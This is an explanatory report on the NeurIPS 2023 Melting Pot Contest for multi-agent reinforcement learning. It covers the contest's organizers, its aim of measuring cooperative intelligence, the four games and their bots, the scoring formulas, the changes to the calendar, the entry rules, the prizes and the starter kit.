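# The NeurIPS 2023 Melting Pot Contest: organization, aims and rules

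## Who ran the contest and what it was meant to achieve

The Melting Pot Contest was a machine-learning competition that ran from late August to late November 2023 as part of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest academic conferences. Researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity registered in England), Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) organized it, and the competition platform AIcrowd hosted it. Entrants built groups of game-playing programs. The organizers placed members of each group in games with other programs that the entrants had never seen, and ranked the entries by how much reward the group's members collected. They hoped a high score would show that a group's members could cooperate with unfamiliar programs.

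### The games and their vocabulary

The contest belongs to the field of multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). In reinforcement learning, a program, or agent, tries out actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In MARL, several agents do this in a shared environment, so the best behaviour for each depends on what the others do. The organizers focused on mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. In a shared fishery, for example, the whole fleet gains if every boat limits its catch, but each boat gains more if it keeps fishing while the others hold back, which makes cooperation hard to sustain.

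Clean Up, one of the four games in the contest, has the same structure. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which seven players move around a map that contains an orchard and a river. A player earns one point for each apple it collects. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, and apples grow more slowly as it increases, until they stop growing altogether. A player can clean the river, but has to leave the orchard to do so and earns nothing directly for the work. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player from the game for 50 time steps, which they can use to punish a freeloader or get rid of a rival.

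In Melting Pot, the software suite that contains Clean Up, the *substrate* is a game's map, objects and rules, without the players. The *focal population* is the group of agents that an entrant submits. The *background population* is a group of agents, or "bots", that the organizers trained beforehand and that the focal agents meet only in testing. A *scenario* is a test that combines a substrate with a background population and sets how many focal and background players take part.

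Focal agents are the minority in a "visitor mode" scenario and the majority in a "resident mode" scenario. In one visitor scenario of Clean Up, three focal agents join four bots that spend much of their time cleaning and do not react if the visitors only eat. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the focal agents serve the general welfare best here by eating, since the bots are already taking care of the cleaning. In a resident scenario, four focal agents share the map with three bots that eat apples and never clean, so the focal agents must do all the cleaning and still get back to the orchard before the apples are gone. An agent that always behaves the same way will therefore do badly in some scenarios. The suite's name refers to this mixing of two populations, by analogy with immigrants from many cultures settling in the same place.

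*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a company that makes self-driving cars to show why agents should be tested with strangers. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and it cannot train them with every human driver or rival vehicle they will meet. Agents that have trained only with one another may also have adapted so closely to each other's habits that they fail with anyone else. New tests can also be easier to build for multi-agent games, because a new set of bots is enough to change the problem that the focal agents face. A new test for a single agent can take as much work as building a new computer game.

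### Cooperative intelligence

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) write in *Melting Pot Contest*, their report on the results, that the contest aimed to advance the "cooperative intelligence" of AI systems. They define this as an agent's "ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and with many kinds of partner.

The wording comes from a well-known definition of intelligence in general. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared ten definitions by psychologists and other researchers. In all of them, an individual interacts with an environment, succeeds or fails at some goal, and has to cope with situations it could not fully anticipate. Legg and Hutter condensed this into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make the idea testable, they gave the agent a reward signal, so that the goal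 of any task is to collect as much reward as possible. Melting Pot also uses a reward signal in this way.

The contest's organizers added a range of partners and a condition about social welfare to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The range of partners is a fairly natural extension, because other agents are part of any agent's environment. It also drew on a 2011 proposal by José Hernández-Orallo and others that a realistic measure of intelligence should give more weight to environments containing agents with social abilities. The condition about social welfare is a larger departure. An agent that grows rich by robbing its neighbours in enough different settings is intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition, but it is not cooperatively intelligent under the contest's. The organizers used the simplest measure of social welfare, the sum of all players' expected rewards, including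 those of the bots. They acknowledged that other measures also have appeal, such as those that give priority to the worst-off player.

The ranking, however, was narrower than the definition, because it used the average reward of the focal agents and left out the bots' reward. To compensate for this, the organizers chose only scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. On its page *Melting Pot Contest 2023* (2023), the Cooperative AI Foundation went further and told entrants that agents "must engage in cooperative behaviour" to earn a high return, for instance by settling on outcomes that are good for the group or by punishing defectors.

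A scenario can offer both a cooperative and an uncooperative route to a high score. When it does, the score alone does not show whether an agent cooperated well or successfully exploited others. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, later found that the top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that did not call for prosocial abilities.

### Why "differential" progress

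The organizers also wanted "differential" progress, meaning progress on skills that are more useful for cooperation than for other purposes. The worry behind this aim comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda co-written by Joel Leibo, who later helped organize the contest.

Their central example is commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if, and only if, the other cooperates, the other player prefers to cooperate and the dilemma is gone. But the same power lets a player make credible threats, such as to ruin both sides unless the other gives in. Other social skills can also be used for harm as well as cooperation. An agent that understands its partners' needs also understands their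 weaknesses, and one that can convince others of its honesty is well placed to deceive them.

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesized that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm, and they did not conclude that the research should stop. Gains in cooperative skill add up, whereas gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. The argument is weaker if only a few agents acquire the skills, or if coercion destroys wealth rather than merely transferring it, although the researchers thought that deterrence would often restrain destructive coercion. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when firms collude on prices. Dafoe and colleagues therefore asked whether there were skills biased towards cooperation. One candidate was "cheap talk", or communication without binding force, because a listener who gains nothing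 from it can ignore it. Another was a contract that takes effect only when every party consents.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar series had already covered this idea in early 2022, when Jesse Clifton, another of the contest's organizers, and Sammy Martin gave a talk on the motivation for differential progress and how to measure it. The contest report adopts the aim "to the extent that this is possible". In practice, achieving it depended on the choice of games and scenarios, because the ranking did not penalize harm to the bots.

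### Secondary aims and the claim to novelty

The Foundation also wanted to build agreement on how to measure cooperation and to bring more researchers into the subject. The first aim responded to a 2021 complaint by Leibo and colleagues that MARL had no broadly accepted set of tests, which made it hard for researchers to compare algorithms on equal terms. To widen participation, the organizers offered computing credits and travel grants as well as prizes.

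In the proposal's abstract, which NeurIPS (2023) published in its competition programme, the organizers also stated a more unusual aim. They wanted to assess what "current definitions of cooperative intelligence" imply for the solutions that people build. The contest was thus partly a test of how it measured cooperative intelligence. On this view, a winning entry that did not cooperate would still be informative, even if it disappointed people who wanted better cooperators.

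The same abstract lists four ways in which Melting Pot went beyond earlier contests and benchmarks:

- It focuses on mixed-motive games, where others had used purely cooperative or purely competitive ones.
- It tests whether agents can cooperate with co-players they have not met before.
- It consists of a suite of environments instead of a single one.
- It includes games with more than seven players.

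Individually, some of these points are less new than they look. Leibo and colleagues had themselves noted that every entry has to cope with unfamiliar opponents in tournaments like those made famous by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, where researchers submit strategies that play one another. The Neural MMO challenge, in the same NeurIPS programme, also had many players, with 128 in one world. Clean Up has exactly seven players, just short of the fourth criterion, though the other three games have eight, nine and sixteen. The contest has a stronger claim to novelty in combining these points. Trivedi and colleagues wrote that earlier contests had covered bargaining, negotiation, social learning and teamwork with unfamiliar partners, but that the field still lacked a general benchmark for learning agents in mixed-motive settings across different environments and populations.

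### Organizers, sponsors and judges

Nine people organized the contest, and four academics formed an advisory board. The affiliations below are from NeurIPS and AIcrowd (2023), and several people have since moved.

| Role | Name | Affiliation in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizer | Rakshit Trivedi | MIT |
| Organizer | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT |
| Organizer | Akbir Khan | University College London (UCL); Cooperative AI Foundation |
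| Organizer | Jesse Clifton | Center on Long-Term Risk; North Carolina State University; Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Organizer | Lewis Hammond | University of Oxford; Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Organizer | Joel Leibo | Google DeepMind |
| Organizer | Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán | Google DeepMind |
| Organizer | John Agapiou | Google DeepMind |
| Organizer | Jayd Matyas | Google DeepMind |
| Adviser | Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon University |
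| Adviser | Jakob Foerster | University of Oxford |
| Adviser | Natasha Jaques | University of Washington |
| Adviser | José Hernández-Orallo | Universitat Politècnica de València |

All four Google DeepMind organizers had co-written both the 2021 and 2022 Melting Pot papers. The organizers therefore included the people who knew the test suite best and had the most to gain from its adoption as a standard. AIcrowd supplied the submission system, automated evaluation, leaderboard and discussion forum.

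The Foundation had planned from early on to award prizes and host tournaments. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures, funded it with a $15 million founding grant, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry.

Accounts of who sponsored the contest differ. The Foundation named itself and Google DeepMind as sponsors, and Trivedi and colleagues credited the same two with making the prizes and computing grants possible. They thanked AIcrowd separately for hosting and for the computing power used for the large-scale evaluations. But AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* (2023) list AIcrowd and Google DeepMind as "Sponsors" and the Foundation as an organizer. The most likely explanation is that the rules used "Sponsors" as a legal term for the bodies formally staging the event, and that the Foundation and Google DeepMind paid for the prizes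 and grants. A clause limiting the Foundation's liability for paying prize money fits this explanation.

Software scored each entry on its games in the hidden scenarios, and the scores determined the ranking, with no jury involved. The organizers had made their judgements about what counts as cooperation much earlier, when they selected the games and designed the bots. They alone decided whether an entry was eligible for a prize, and their decision was final in any dispute. They could also disqualify two teams whose entries were nearly identical and withhold prize money from teams that did not release their code. AIcrowd introduced the four academics as an "advisory board of leading academics", but neither it nor the Foundation gave them any part in scoring. Three of them appeared at the conference. On the contest's session page, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues listed Conitzer, Foerster and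 Jaques as panellists alongside Leibo, in a discussion scheduled after the announcement of the winners.

### Acceptance by NeurIPS

The organizers first had to win a place in the conference's competition track, then in its seventh year. The call for competitions (NeurIPS, 2023) asked for proposals of at most eight pages by 27 April 2023, with decisions due by 24 May. A committee of specialists in machine learning and in running competitions reviewed the proposals. It considered the scientific question and its relevance, the feasibility of the task, the availability of baselines (reference agents for comparison), and the soundness and fairness of the evaluation. It also considered the schedule, the organizing team's experience and diversity, and the plan for attracting participants. Ciccone, Qin and Albrecht (2023) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Competitions* that they had selected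 20 proposals, including the Melting Pot Contest, which was one of three under the heading of multi-agent learning.

Under a new rule, organizers of competitions accepted for 2023 had to write up their results and submit the paper to the 2024 NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track, which reviews new data collections and tests. Reviewers would have access to the original proposal, and organizers would have to justify any departure from it. Ciccone and colleagues gave scientific rigour, transparency and reproducibility as the reasons. The rule makes it harder for organizers to quietly change their measure of success after seeing the results, which matters in a contest whose measure was itself under study. Trivedi and colleagues presented the Melting Pot paper at NeurIPS on 11 December 2024, and several contestants were co-authors.

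## What entrants submitted and how it was scored against unfamiliar partners

An entry consisted of four focal populations, one for each game. AIcrowd's rules let entrants design and train their agents however they liked, as long as the agents did not contact outside resources during the evaluation. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, a population could contain many different agents or just one. If a test had six focal players, the evaluation software drew six from the population, so a population with a single agent filled all six places with copies of it.

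Each agent saw the game as an image covering 11 by 11 map tiles, mostly in front of the player, with 8 by 8 pixels per tile. The organizers' starter kit shrank each tile to one pixel to speed up training, which made no significant difference to performance in their tests. The agents could signal to one another only through their moves, and they had to work out for themselves which other players came from their own population.

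### The four games

The Melting Pot suite contains more than 50 substrates. Trivedi and colleagues looked for a small set that was varied and solvable, and in which the best outcome for the group required different kinds of cooperation.

**Clean Up** is the seven-player game of apples and river pollution described above. The group needs only two players cleaning at a time for apples to grow fastest, but each player would rather leave the job to somebody else.

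In **Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena**, eight players collect green items (cooperation) and red items (defection). When one player hits another with a beam, the two play a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the items they are carrying. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Players can cooperate to different degrees, because the share of green items in a player's inventory counts as its probability of cooperating. Every player starts with one item of each colour, so one that picks up three more green items cooperates with probability 4/5. Under the payoffs Agapiou and colleagues list, two such players earn 2.76 points each when they meet. If one had picked up three red items instead, it would have earned 3.84 and the other 0.84. Two players that each picked up three extra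 red items would earn 1.56 each.

**Allelopathic Harvest** puts sixteen players in a field of 348 berry plants, divided equally at the start between red, green and blue. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, and a field of a single colour would ripen three times as fast as the even mix. But half of the players get two points for a red berry and one for any other, while the other half get two for green and one for any other, so they disagree about which colour to plant. Planting also takes time that a player could spend eating.

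**Territory: Rooms** starts nine players in separate rooms, where they claim walls by painting them. Once the paint on a wall has dried, it gives its owner reward at a steady average rate. Players can coexist peacefully by staying in their own rooms, but any of them can break through the walls and invade. Two hits from a beam destroy a wall permanently or remove a player for the rest of the episode. One invasion can set off others, since an attacking player leaves its own room undefended.

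### How the organizers made the bots

For the background populations, Trivedi and colleagues reused bots from the Melting Pot suite or built new ones by the same process. A designer chooses a target behaviour, such as cleaning the river only while others are cleaning, and looks for a reward that would produce it. The designer can reward a bot for any event in the game, such as hitting another player, and need not use the game's own points.

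Some behaviours are too complex to train with a single reward. For these, the designers train a neural network, called a "puppet", to follow several simple goals. The network receives the current goal as an extra input and earns reward for following it, and the goal changes at random intervals during training. The network blends several simpler policies in proportions that it learns. During play, a short hand-written script switches the goals using rules of the form "if this event happens, run that behaviour". For the conditional cleaner, the network learns how to clean and the script controls when it does so.

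Some bots did not need a script. The aggressive bots in Territory: Rooms learned from the game's ordinary rewards, but Agapiou and colleagues trained them alongside others that earned a bonus for firing at players. This made them aggressive, but they still pursued the walls, which are the source of reward. For Allelopathic Harvest, the designers trained a larger set of bots and picked those that tended more strongly to plant red or green.

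The bots also have to work with focal agents that their designers have never seen. Leibo and colleagues therefore included some training partners that were likely to behave like future focal agents. They then ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, including some it had not trained with, and rejected it if it failed to do what it was trained for. Passing this test shows that a bot behaves as intended among other bots, but it is weaker evidence about how the bot behaves with an entrant's agents, particularly if those agents play in a way that no trained agent would.

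### The public scenarios

Entrants could study 22 scenarios, including their code and bots. The counts below come from the appendix's list and the descriptions by Agapiou and colleagues.

| Game | Players | Public scenarios | Resident mode | Visitor mode | Focal players in a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 or 14 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 to 6 |
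| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 to 7 |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 or 8 |

Three of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios feature "grim reciprocators", bots that begin by cooperating but retaliate when another player defects against them. The strictest kind defects for the rest of the episode after a single defection. A more lenient kind retaliates only after a second, and one scenario mixes bots that retaliate after one, two or three. A lone visitor among seven of the strictest bots does well by cooperating throughout. In another scenario, the seven bots cooperate unconditionally, and the visitor earns most by defecting every time. The two groups behave alike until somebody defects, and by then the visitor may have lost the bots' cooperation for the rest of the episode.

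Several Clean Up scenarios test whether focal agents can get help from bots that will not work alone. In one, six focal agents share the map with a bot that cleans whenever at least two others are cleaning and stops if all the focal agents leave to eat. In another, three focal agents visit four bots that alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating. An efficient group would clean while the bots eat, so that somebody is always cleaning the river.

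In Allelopathic Harvest, one scenario places four focal agents that prefer red berries among twelve bots that plant green. The focal agents are too few to change the colour of the field and do better by going along with the majority. When there are fourteen focal agents and two bots, the focal agents are numerous enough to set the convention themselves, and may need to punish bots that plant against it. The Territory scenarios use either aggressive or inactive bots. A lone focal agent among eight inactive bots can claim far more than its own room, and Agapiou and colleagues treat a very high reward there as a sign that the agent has noticed this opportunity.

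### Groups of unknown size

Entrants did not know how many of their agents would take part in a given hidden scenario. In visitor mode, with the focal agents in the minority, a scenario usually tests whether they can adapt to the bots' way of doing things. In resident mode, their own cooperation has to survive the arrival of strangers. (The main text of the contest report misprints the condition for visitor mode, so that it is the same as the one for resident mode. The appendix has it right.)

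The uncertainty matters because a habit that is harmless in one agent, such as only eating in Clean Up, can be ruinous when many agents share it. Leibo and colleagues designed the protocol to penalize mixtures of specialists, which an entrant might submit to solve this problem. The software draws each focal player independently, so the entrant cannot fix the division of labour in advance. Suppose half of a population's agents only clean and the other half only eat. In a scenario with four focal players, there is a 1 in 16 chance of drawing no cleaners and the same chance of drawing only cleaners. The chance of drawing exactly two of each is only 3 in 8. Agents do better if they can do both jobs and choose between them during play based on what the others are doing.

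### The held-out scenarios

The organizers ranked entries on 51 new scenarios, whose code and bots they kept from entrants. The new scenarios used the same maps and rules as the public ones, and Trivedi and colleagues built them from the same broad classes to keep the two sets similar in the respects that mattered.

The differences were in who was playing. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the organizers varied the numbers of focal agents and bots, the mode (resident or visitor), and the types of bot. Some scenarios had bots that reciprocate, others had bots that follow a convention, and others mixed the two. When the organizers later labelled the scenarios for analysis, they noted that some were in neither mode. A scenario would be in neither mode if it had equal numbers of focal agents and bots, which is possible in the eight- and sixteen-player games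 but did not occur in the public set.

The hidden scenarios therefore tested whether agents could handle new combinations of fairly familiar partners. An agent that had learned to deal with grim reciprocators in the public scenarios might well meet a variation on them in the final. Trivedi and colleagues suspected afterwards that the public and hidden scenarios were more alike than they had expected, which would have made it easier to succeed by tailoring agents to the public ones.

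### Return, cooperative intelligence and social welfare

In each scenario, the software recorded the focal per-capita return, averaged over repeated episodes. For a scenario with N players, of whom m are focal, the formula is:

R̄ = (1/m) × (c₁R₁ + c₂R₂ + … + c_N R_N)

Here Rᵢ is player i's expected total reward over an episode, and cᵢ is 1 if the player is focal and 0 if it is a bot. The bots' rewards are therefore not counted, and the bots affect the result only through how their behavior changes the focal agents' rewards.

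Trivedi and colleagues then defined the cooperative intelligence of an entrant's method as the average of this return over scenarios:

CI(F) = ∫ R̄(F(M) | S) dP(S)

F is the method that produces a focal population for each substrate M, S is a scenario, and P gives the weight of each scenario in the average. The definition assumes that the scenarios call for cooperation.

Their measure of social welfare, by contrast, covers everyone on the map:

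w = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N

The formula for cooperative intelligence does not contain w, so an agent can raise its score while lowering welfare, as a single encounter in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. If a focal agent cooperates with a bot that always cooperates, each gets 3 points, for a total of 6. If the agent defects, it gets 5 and the bot gets nothing, so the agent's return rises by 2 points while welfare falls by 1. In one of the public scenarios, all the bots always cooperate. This scenario arguably meets the organizers' condition that an agent should be *able* to achieve its goals while promoting welfare, since a cooperative agent still earns something, but an agent scores highest by defecting.

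Agapiou and colleagues had a practical reason for not using the sum of all rewards as Melting Pot's main measure. Some games in the full suite are zero-sum, so the players' rewards add up to zero however well they play. None of the contest's four games is zero-sum, so this reason did not apply to them.

### From a return to a final score

Returns from different games are not directly comparable, because a good result in one game may be a poor one in another. The organizers therefore rescaled each return using the results of baseline agents in the same scenario:

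scenario score = (focal return − worst baseline) ÷ (best baseline − worst baseline)

In an invented example, the worst baseline in a scenario earns 20 and the best earns 120. A focal population that earns 145 scores (145 − 20) ÷ (120 − 20), or 1.25, and one that earns 10 scores −0.1. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

According to AIcrowd's contest page, the software averaged the scenario scores within each substrate, then averaged the four substrate scores to get the final score. A hypothetical entry that scored 1.6, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.5 on the four substrates would get a final score of 1.10, beating the best baseline overall despite falling short of it on two substrates.

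A final score of 1 is demanding because the best baseline can be a different agent in each scenario. It means matching a composite of the best results, which perhaps no single baseline achieved across all scenarios. Where the baselines performed alike, small differences in return produce large differences in score. If the worst baseline had earned 20 and the best 30, a return of 45 would have scored 2.5, and one such result can make up for several poor ones.

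Weighting each substrate equally also meant that scenarios counted unequally. On the public set, each of the three Allelopathic Harvest scenarios makes up a twelfth of the final score and each of the nine Clean Up scenarios makes up a thirty-sixth, so the same improvement counts three times as much in a Harvest scenario. Some of the 51 held-out scenarios must also have counted more than others, because 51 scenarios cannot be divided evenly among four substrates.

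### Which baselines set the marks

The marks came from the agents that Agapiou and colleagues had tested for *Melting Pot 2.0*. These included agents trained with three reinforcement learning methods and "prosocial" versions that shared rewards between players during training. They also included a random agent, which ignored its observations, and an "exploiter", which trained directly on the test scenario. None of these was the simple starter agent that the organizers gave entrants to build on.

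The contest report gives two accounts of how these agents set the scale. Trivedi and colleagues write in one passage that they used the best and worst baseline scores from *Melting Pot 2.0*, but in another that the two extremes came from the random agent and the exploiter. AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, posted during the contest, explains the discrepancy. The leaderboard at first set the random agent at 0 and the exploiter at 1. The organizers then noticed that *Melting Pot 2.0* used a different rule and switched to the lowest and highest baseline scores in each scenario, both for the leaderboard and for the final evaluation.

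The two rules give the same result in most scenarios. In the Clean Up scenario with three bots that never clean, however, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, so the original rule would have divided by a number close to zero. This could have turned small differences between entries into huge ones.

The organizers told entrants that they expected no significant change in the rankings, because the correction would rescale every team's score in a scenario by the same factor. This preserves the rankings within a scenario, but it can change rankings based on an average over several. Suppose one team scores 2.0 and 0 in two scenarios, and another scores 0.9 in both. The first team leads with an average of 1.0 to 0.9. If a correction halves all scores in the first scenario, the averages become 0.5 and 0.675, and the second team leads. The organizers may still have been right about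 the actual leaderboard if the corrections were small or the leading teams were far enough apart.

The source of the marks for the held-out scenarios is less clear. The published baseline results covered the suite's own scenarios, and the 51 new ones needed their own marks. Trivedi and colleagues write that many teams improved on the published benchmark results "measured on the same scenarios". They may have rerun the baselines on the held-out scenarios, but neither they nor AIcrowd says whether this happened, or whether a new exploiter was trained for each one. Without new exploiters, the upper mark would have been lower in any scenario where an exploiter would have scored highest, and a score above 1 would have been easier to reach.

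## Calendar, entry rules and support for entrants

All entries competed in one ranking, whatever their method or computing budget. Under AIcrowd's rules, the organizers could highlight solutions that needed few resources, but there was no separate prize for them.

### The three phases

According to Trivedi and colleagues, teams first developed their agents on public scenarios, then tried them on a sample of the hidden ones, and finally chose which submissions should count.

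| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | What teams could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | Submit twice a day and study the scenarios' code and bots |
| Practice generalization | 12 held-out (3 per game) | 20 | Revise and resubmit for 10 days, seeing their scores but not the scenarios |
| Final evaluation | All 51 held-out | 80 | Choose up to three earlier submissions, of which the best counted |

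An episode is one complete play of a game. Results vary between episodes, so an average over four is only a rough guide to how good a population is, and a small rise on the development leaderboard could easily have been luck. With 80 episodes, the random error in a scenario's average is typically about 4.5 times smaller (the square root of 80/4). Each submission's final score was based on 4,080 episodes.

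AIcrowd (2023) announced the practice phase while the contest was running, so that teams could judge how their agents might do on hidden scenarios. The official rules had provided for only two phases, development and a final test, and teams would have received only error reports and their final scores from the test.

AIcrowd described the practice scenarios as coming from the same distribution as the final ones. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the organizers drew the 12 practice scenarios from the 51 and then ran the final on all 51, so teams had already received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final scenarios. At two submissions a day for ten days, a team could have compared 20 versions of its agents on those 12. Teams never saw the bots or the code, and the other 39 scenarios were new to them. But the final was a somewhat weaker test than the contest report's term "zero-shot generalization"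 implies, since the term means success with no earlier exposure to the test.

Each team could choose three submissions for the final, which let it hedge, for instance by entering one version tuned closely to the public scenarios and another that was more cautious. If a team missed the deadline for choosing, the organizers would take its three highest-scoring submissions on the public scenarios. If one or two of the three crashed, the team kept its score from whichever had run.

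### Changes to the calendar

The organizers moved the opening date twice. AIcrowd's *Welcome to MeltingPot Challenge 2023* (2023), posted on the contest forum, gave it as 10 August. The official rules gave 25 August, and the final schedule gave 31 August. The rules still had the leaderboard starting on 10 August, fifteen days before the contest was due to open.

The organizers moved the submission deadline earlier, then later. It was 15 November in the forum post and the rules. When the organizers added the practice phase, they scheduled it for 1 to 10 November and moved the deadline to 10 November, which left three days for teams to choose their submissions and a week for the evaluation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's contest page has this version. The final schedule lists a deadline of 18 November and notes that the previous one was 15 November, so there was probably another revision in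 between.

| Step | Forum announcement | Revised schedule | Final schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development begins | 10 August | 31 August | 31 August |
| Applications for computing credits close | Not given | 23 September | 23 September |
| Teams receive credits | 20 August | 25 September | 25 September |
| Submissions close | 15 November | 10 November | 18 November |
| Teams choose submissions | Not given | 11–13 November | 16–18 November |
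| Final evaluation | Not given | 14–20 November | 22–28 November |
| Winners learn their results | Not given | 30 November | 29–30 November |
| NeurIPS | 10–16 December | 10–16 December | 15 December (contest session) |

Entrants had 80 days to submit, 18 fewer than first announced. The Foundation's page advertises a "130+ day contest timeline", which is longer than any of these calendars, even counting to the last day of the conference.

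The final schedule does not give a starting date for the practice phase. If it began on 1 November as planned and ran until submissions closed, it lasted 18 days instead of the ten that Trivedi and colleagues report. Otherwise, it must have started about a week late. Because of the extension, teams had to choose their submissions during the last three days they could still make new ones.

NeurIPS had recommended in its call for competitions that organizers finish by the end of October "at the absolute latest". The contest's first calendar already overran this by two weeks. The final evaluation ended on 28 November, 17 days before the contest's session at the conference on the morning of Friday 15 December. Trivedi and colleagues scheduled talks by Lewis Hammond and Joel Leibo and short presentations by eight teams before the formal announcement of the winners. The rules required the top three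 teams to supply video summaries of their systems beforehand.

### Who could enter and on what terms

Individuals and teams could enter, and the organizers raised the maximum team size from five to ten during the contest. Entrants had to be at least 16 and to have reached the age of majority where they lived (18 in most countries). They could not open a second account or join a second team, because doing so would have made it easy to get around the submission limit.

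Residents of Russia, Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Syria, Quebec, Brazil and Italy could take part but could not receive prizes. The clause that excludes them refers to a "travel grant and Macbook Pro", but the contest offered no MacBook, so AIcrowd probably copied the wording from another competition. Employees of the organizing bodies and their immediate families could also enter but not win. If a team that placed high enough for a prize was ineligible, the prize would go to the next eligible team.

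On its contest page, AIcrowd asked for "creative MARL solutions" (multi-agent reinforcement learning), but the rules did not require agents to learn, and some teams wrote their agents' behaviour by hand. Submissions had to include everything the agents needed, because the agents had no network access during evaluation. Teams that collected their own training data had to share it with the other entrants before the contest ended, under a licence that allowed its use in the contest. This reduced the advantage a team could gain from private data.

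A team could appear in the ranking without publishing anything, but it had to describe its system in writing and, in the final phase, show its code privately to the organizers so that they could validate the entry. To collect a prize, a team had to publish the code for both training and running its agents under a recognized open-source licence, and the code was supposed to reproduce the team's score.

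AIcrowd's leaderboard at first included sample videos of each submission's agents, which rivals could watch for ideas. The organizers removed the videos partway through because they wanted less openness while the contest was running. They told teams they could still record their own agents with the local testing tools.

### Prizes, computing credits and travel grants

The prizes were $5,000 for first place, $3,000 for second and $2,000 for third. The organizers also promised to invite top performers to co-author the contest report.

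AIcrowd and the Foundation published different figures for the support available to entrants. The forum announcement listed a computing budget of $50,000, while the official rules listed $20,000 for travel and computing together. The contest page and the Foundation's page both offered up to $50,000 in computing credits and another $10,000 in travel grants. The $50,000 figure for computing probably applied, because Trivedi and colleagues also give it in their report.

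The organizers meant the credits for people who could not otherwise afford to compete. Trivedi and colleagues describe the recipients as "underrepresented groups or groups with lack of necessary compute", but AIcrowd limited the credits to applicants from a list of eligible countries. AIcrowd gave the application deadline as 22 September in one place and 23 September in another. The organizers planned to hand out the credits on 25 September, which left successful applicants nearly eight weeks to use them before submissions closed.

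Neither Trivedi and colleagues, AIcrowd, nor the Foundation's contest page reports how much credit the organizers awarded or which teams received it. The $50,000 was a ceiling, and the actual total may have been much lower. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* (2025) page reports $33,000 in computing support for contestants in the 2024 successor contest. Without a similar figure for 2023, it is hard to tell whether the credits did much to widen participation.

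Computing power was a constraint for some entrants. Qin, Deng and Deng (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*, describe the entry they built at Xiamen University under the team name "rookie". They used ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network by current standards, and still had to cut some of its connections between layers because their graphics processor was short of memory.

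### The starter kit and other help

The organizers provided a starter kit with working agents, tools for testing them locally and viewing their behaviour, and code for making a submission. The agents ran on RLlib, an open-source library for reinforcement learning, and the kit included code that converted each Melting Pot game into the form RLlib requires. AIcrowd advised teams to use a frozen copy of Melting Pot so that changes to the software would not disrupt their work.

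The starter agents were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that improves an agent's behaviour in small steps by limiting how much each update can change it. They were "independent" learners, meaning that each learned from its own observations and rewards and treated the other players as part of the environment. This is one of the simplest ways to train several agents at once, but teams had to add anything designed to produce cooperation or to prepare agents for players they had not trained with.

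Most submissions built on this baseline, according to Trivedi and colleagues, but not all of them kept PPO. In the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the group MeltingTeam says it started from the organizers' code, compared several learning methods available in RLlib, and then worked mainly with two that performed better and were more stable than PPO.

Entrants could also ask the organizers questions directly. AIcrowd's *Join the Live Townhall Event for MeltingPot Challenge* (2023) invited them to an online meeting on 7 October, with a recording for those who could not attend. AIcrowd's *Join Office Hours* (2023) announced a session on 15 October, with an hour for public discussion of the games, baselines and evaluation, and half an hour for private questions. Both events came more than five weeks after development began and after the deadline for computing credits, so they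 were of little use to anyone still deciding whether they could afford to enter.

### Cheaper training with smaller images

The starter kit saved computing resources mainly by shrinking each map tile to a single pixel, which cut the agent's image from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11. With three colour values per pixel, this reduced the number of inputs from 23,232 to 363, a factor of 64.

With the smaller image, the network has far less to process at each step, and the computer has less to store between network updates. The total computation for training falls by much less than a factor of 64, because the computer still simulates the game and runs the rest of the network. AIcrowd's servers always produced the full image in evaluation, so the kit also included code to shrink it before it reached the agent.

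The organizers said that the smaller images let entrants train agents on modest hardware, and that this attracted more entries from academic laboratories and independent researchers. That is plausible, although they had no similar contest with full-size images for comparison.

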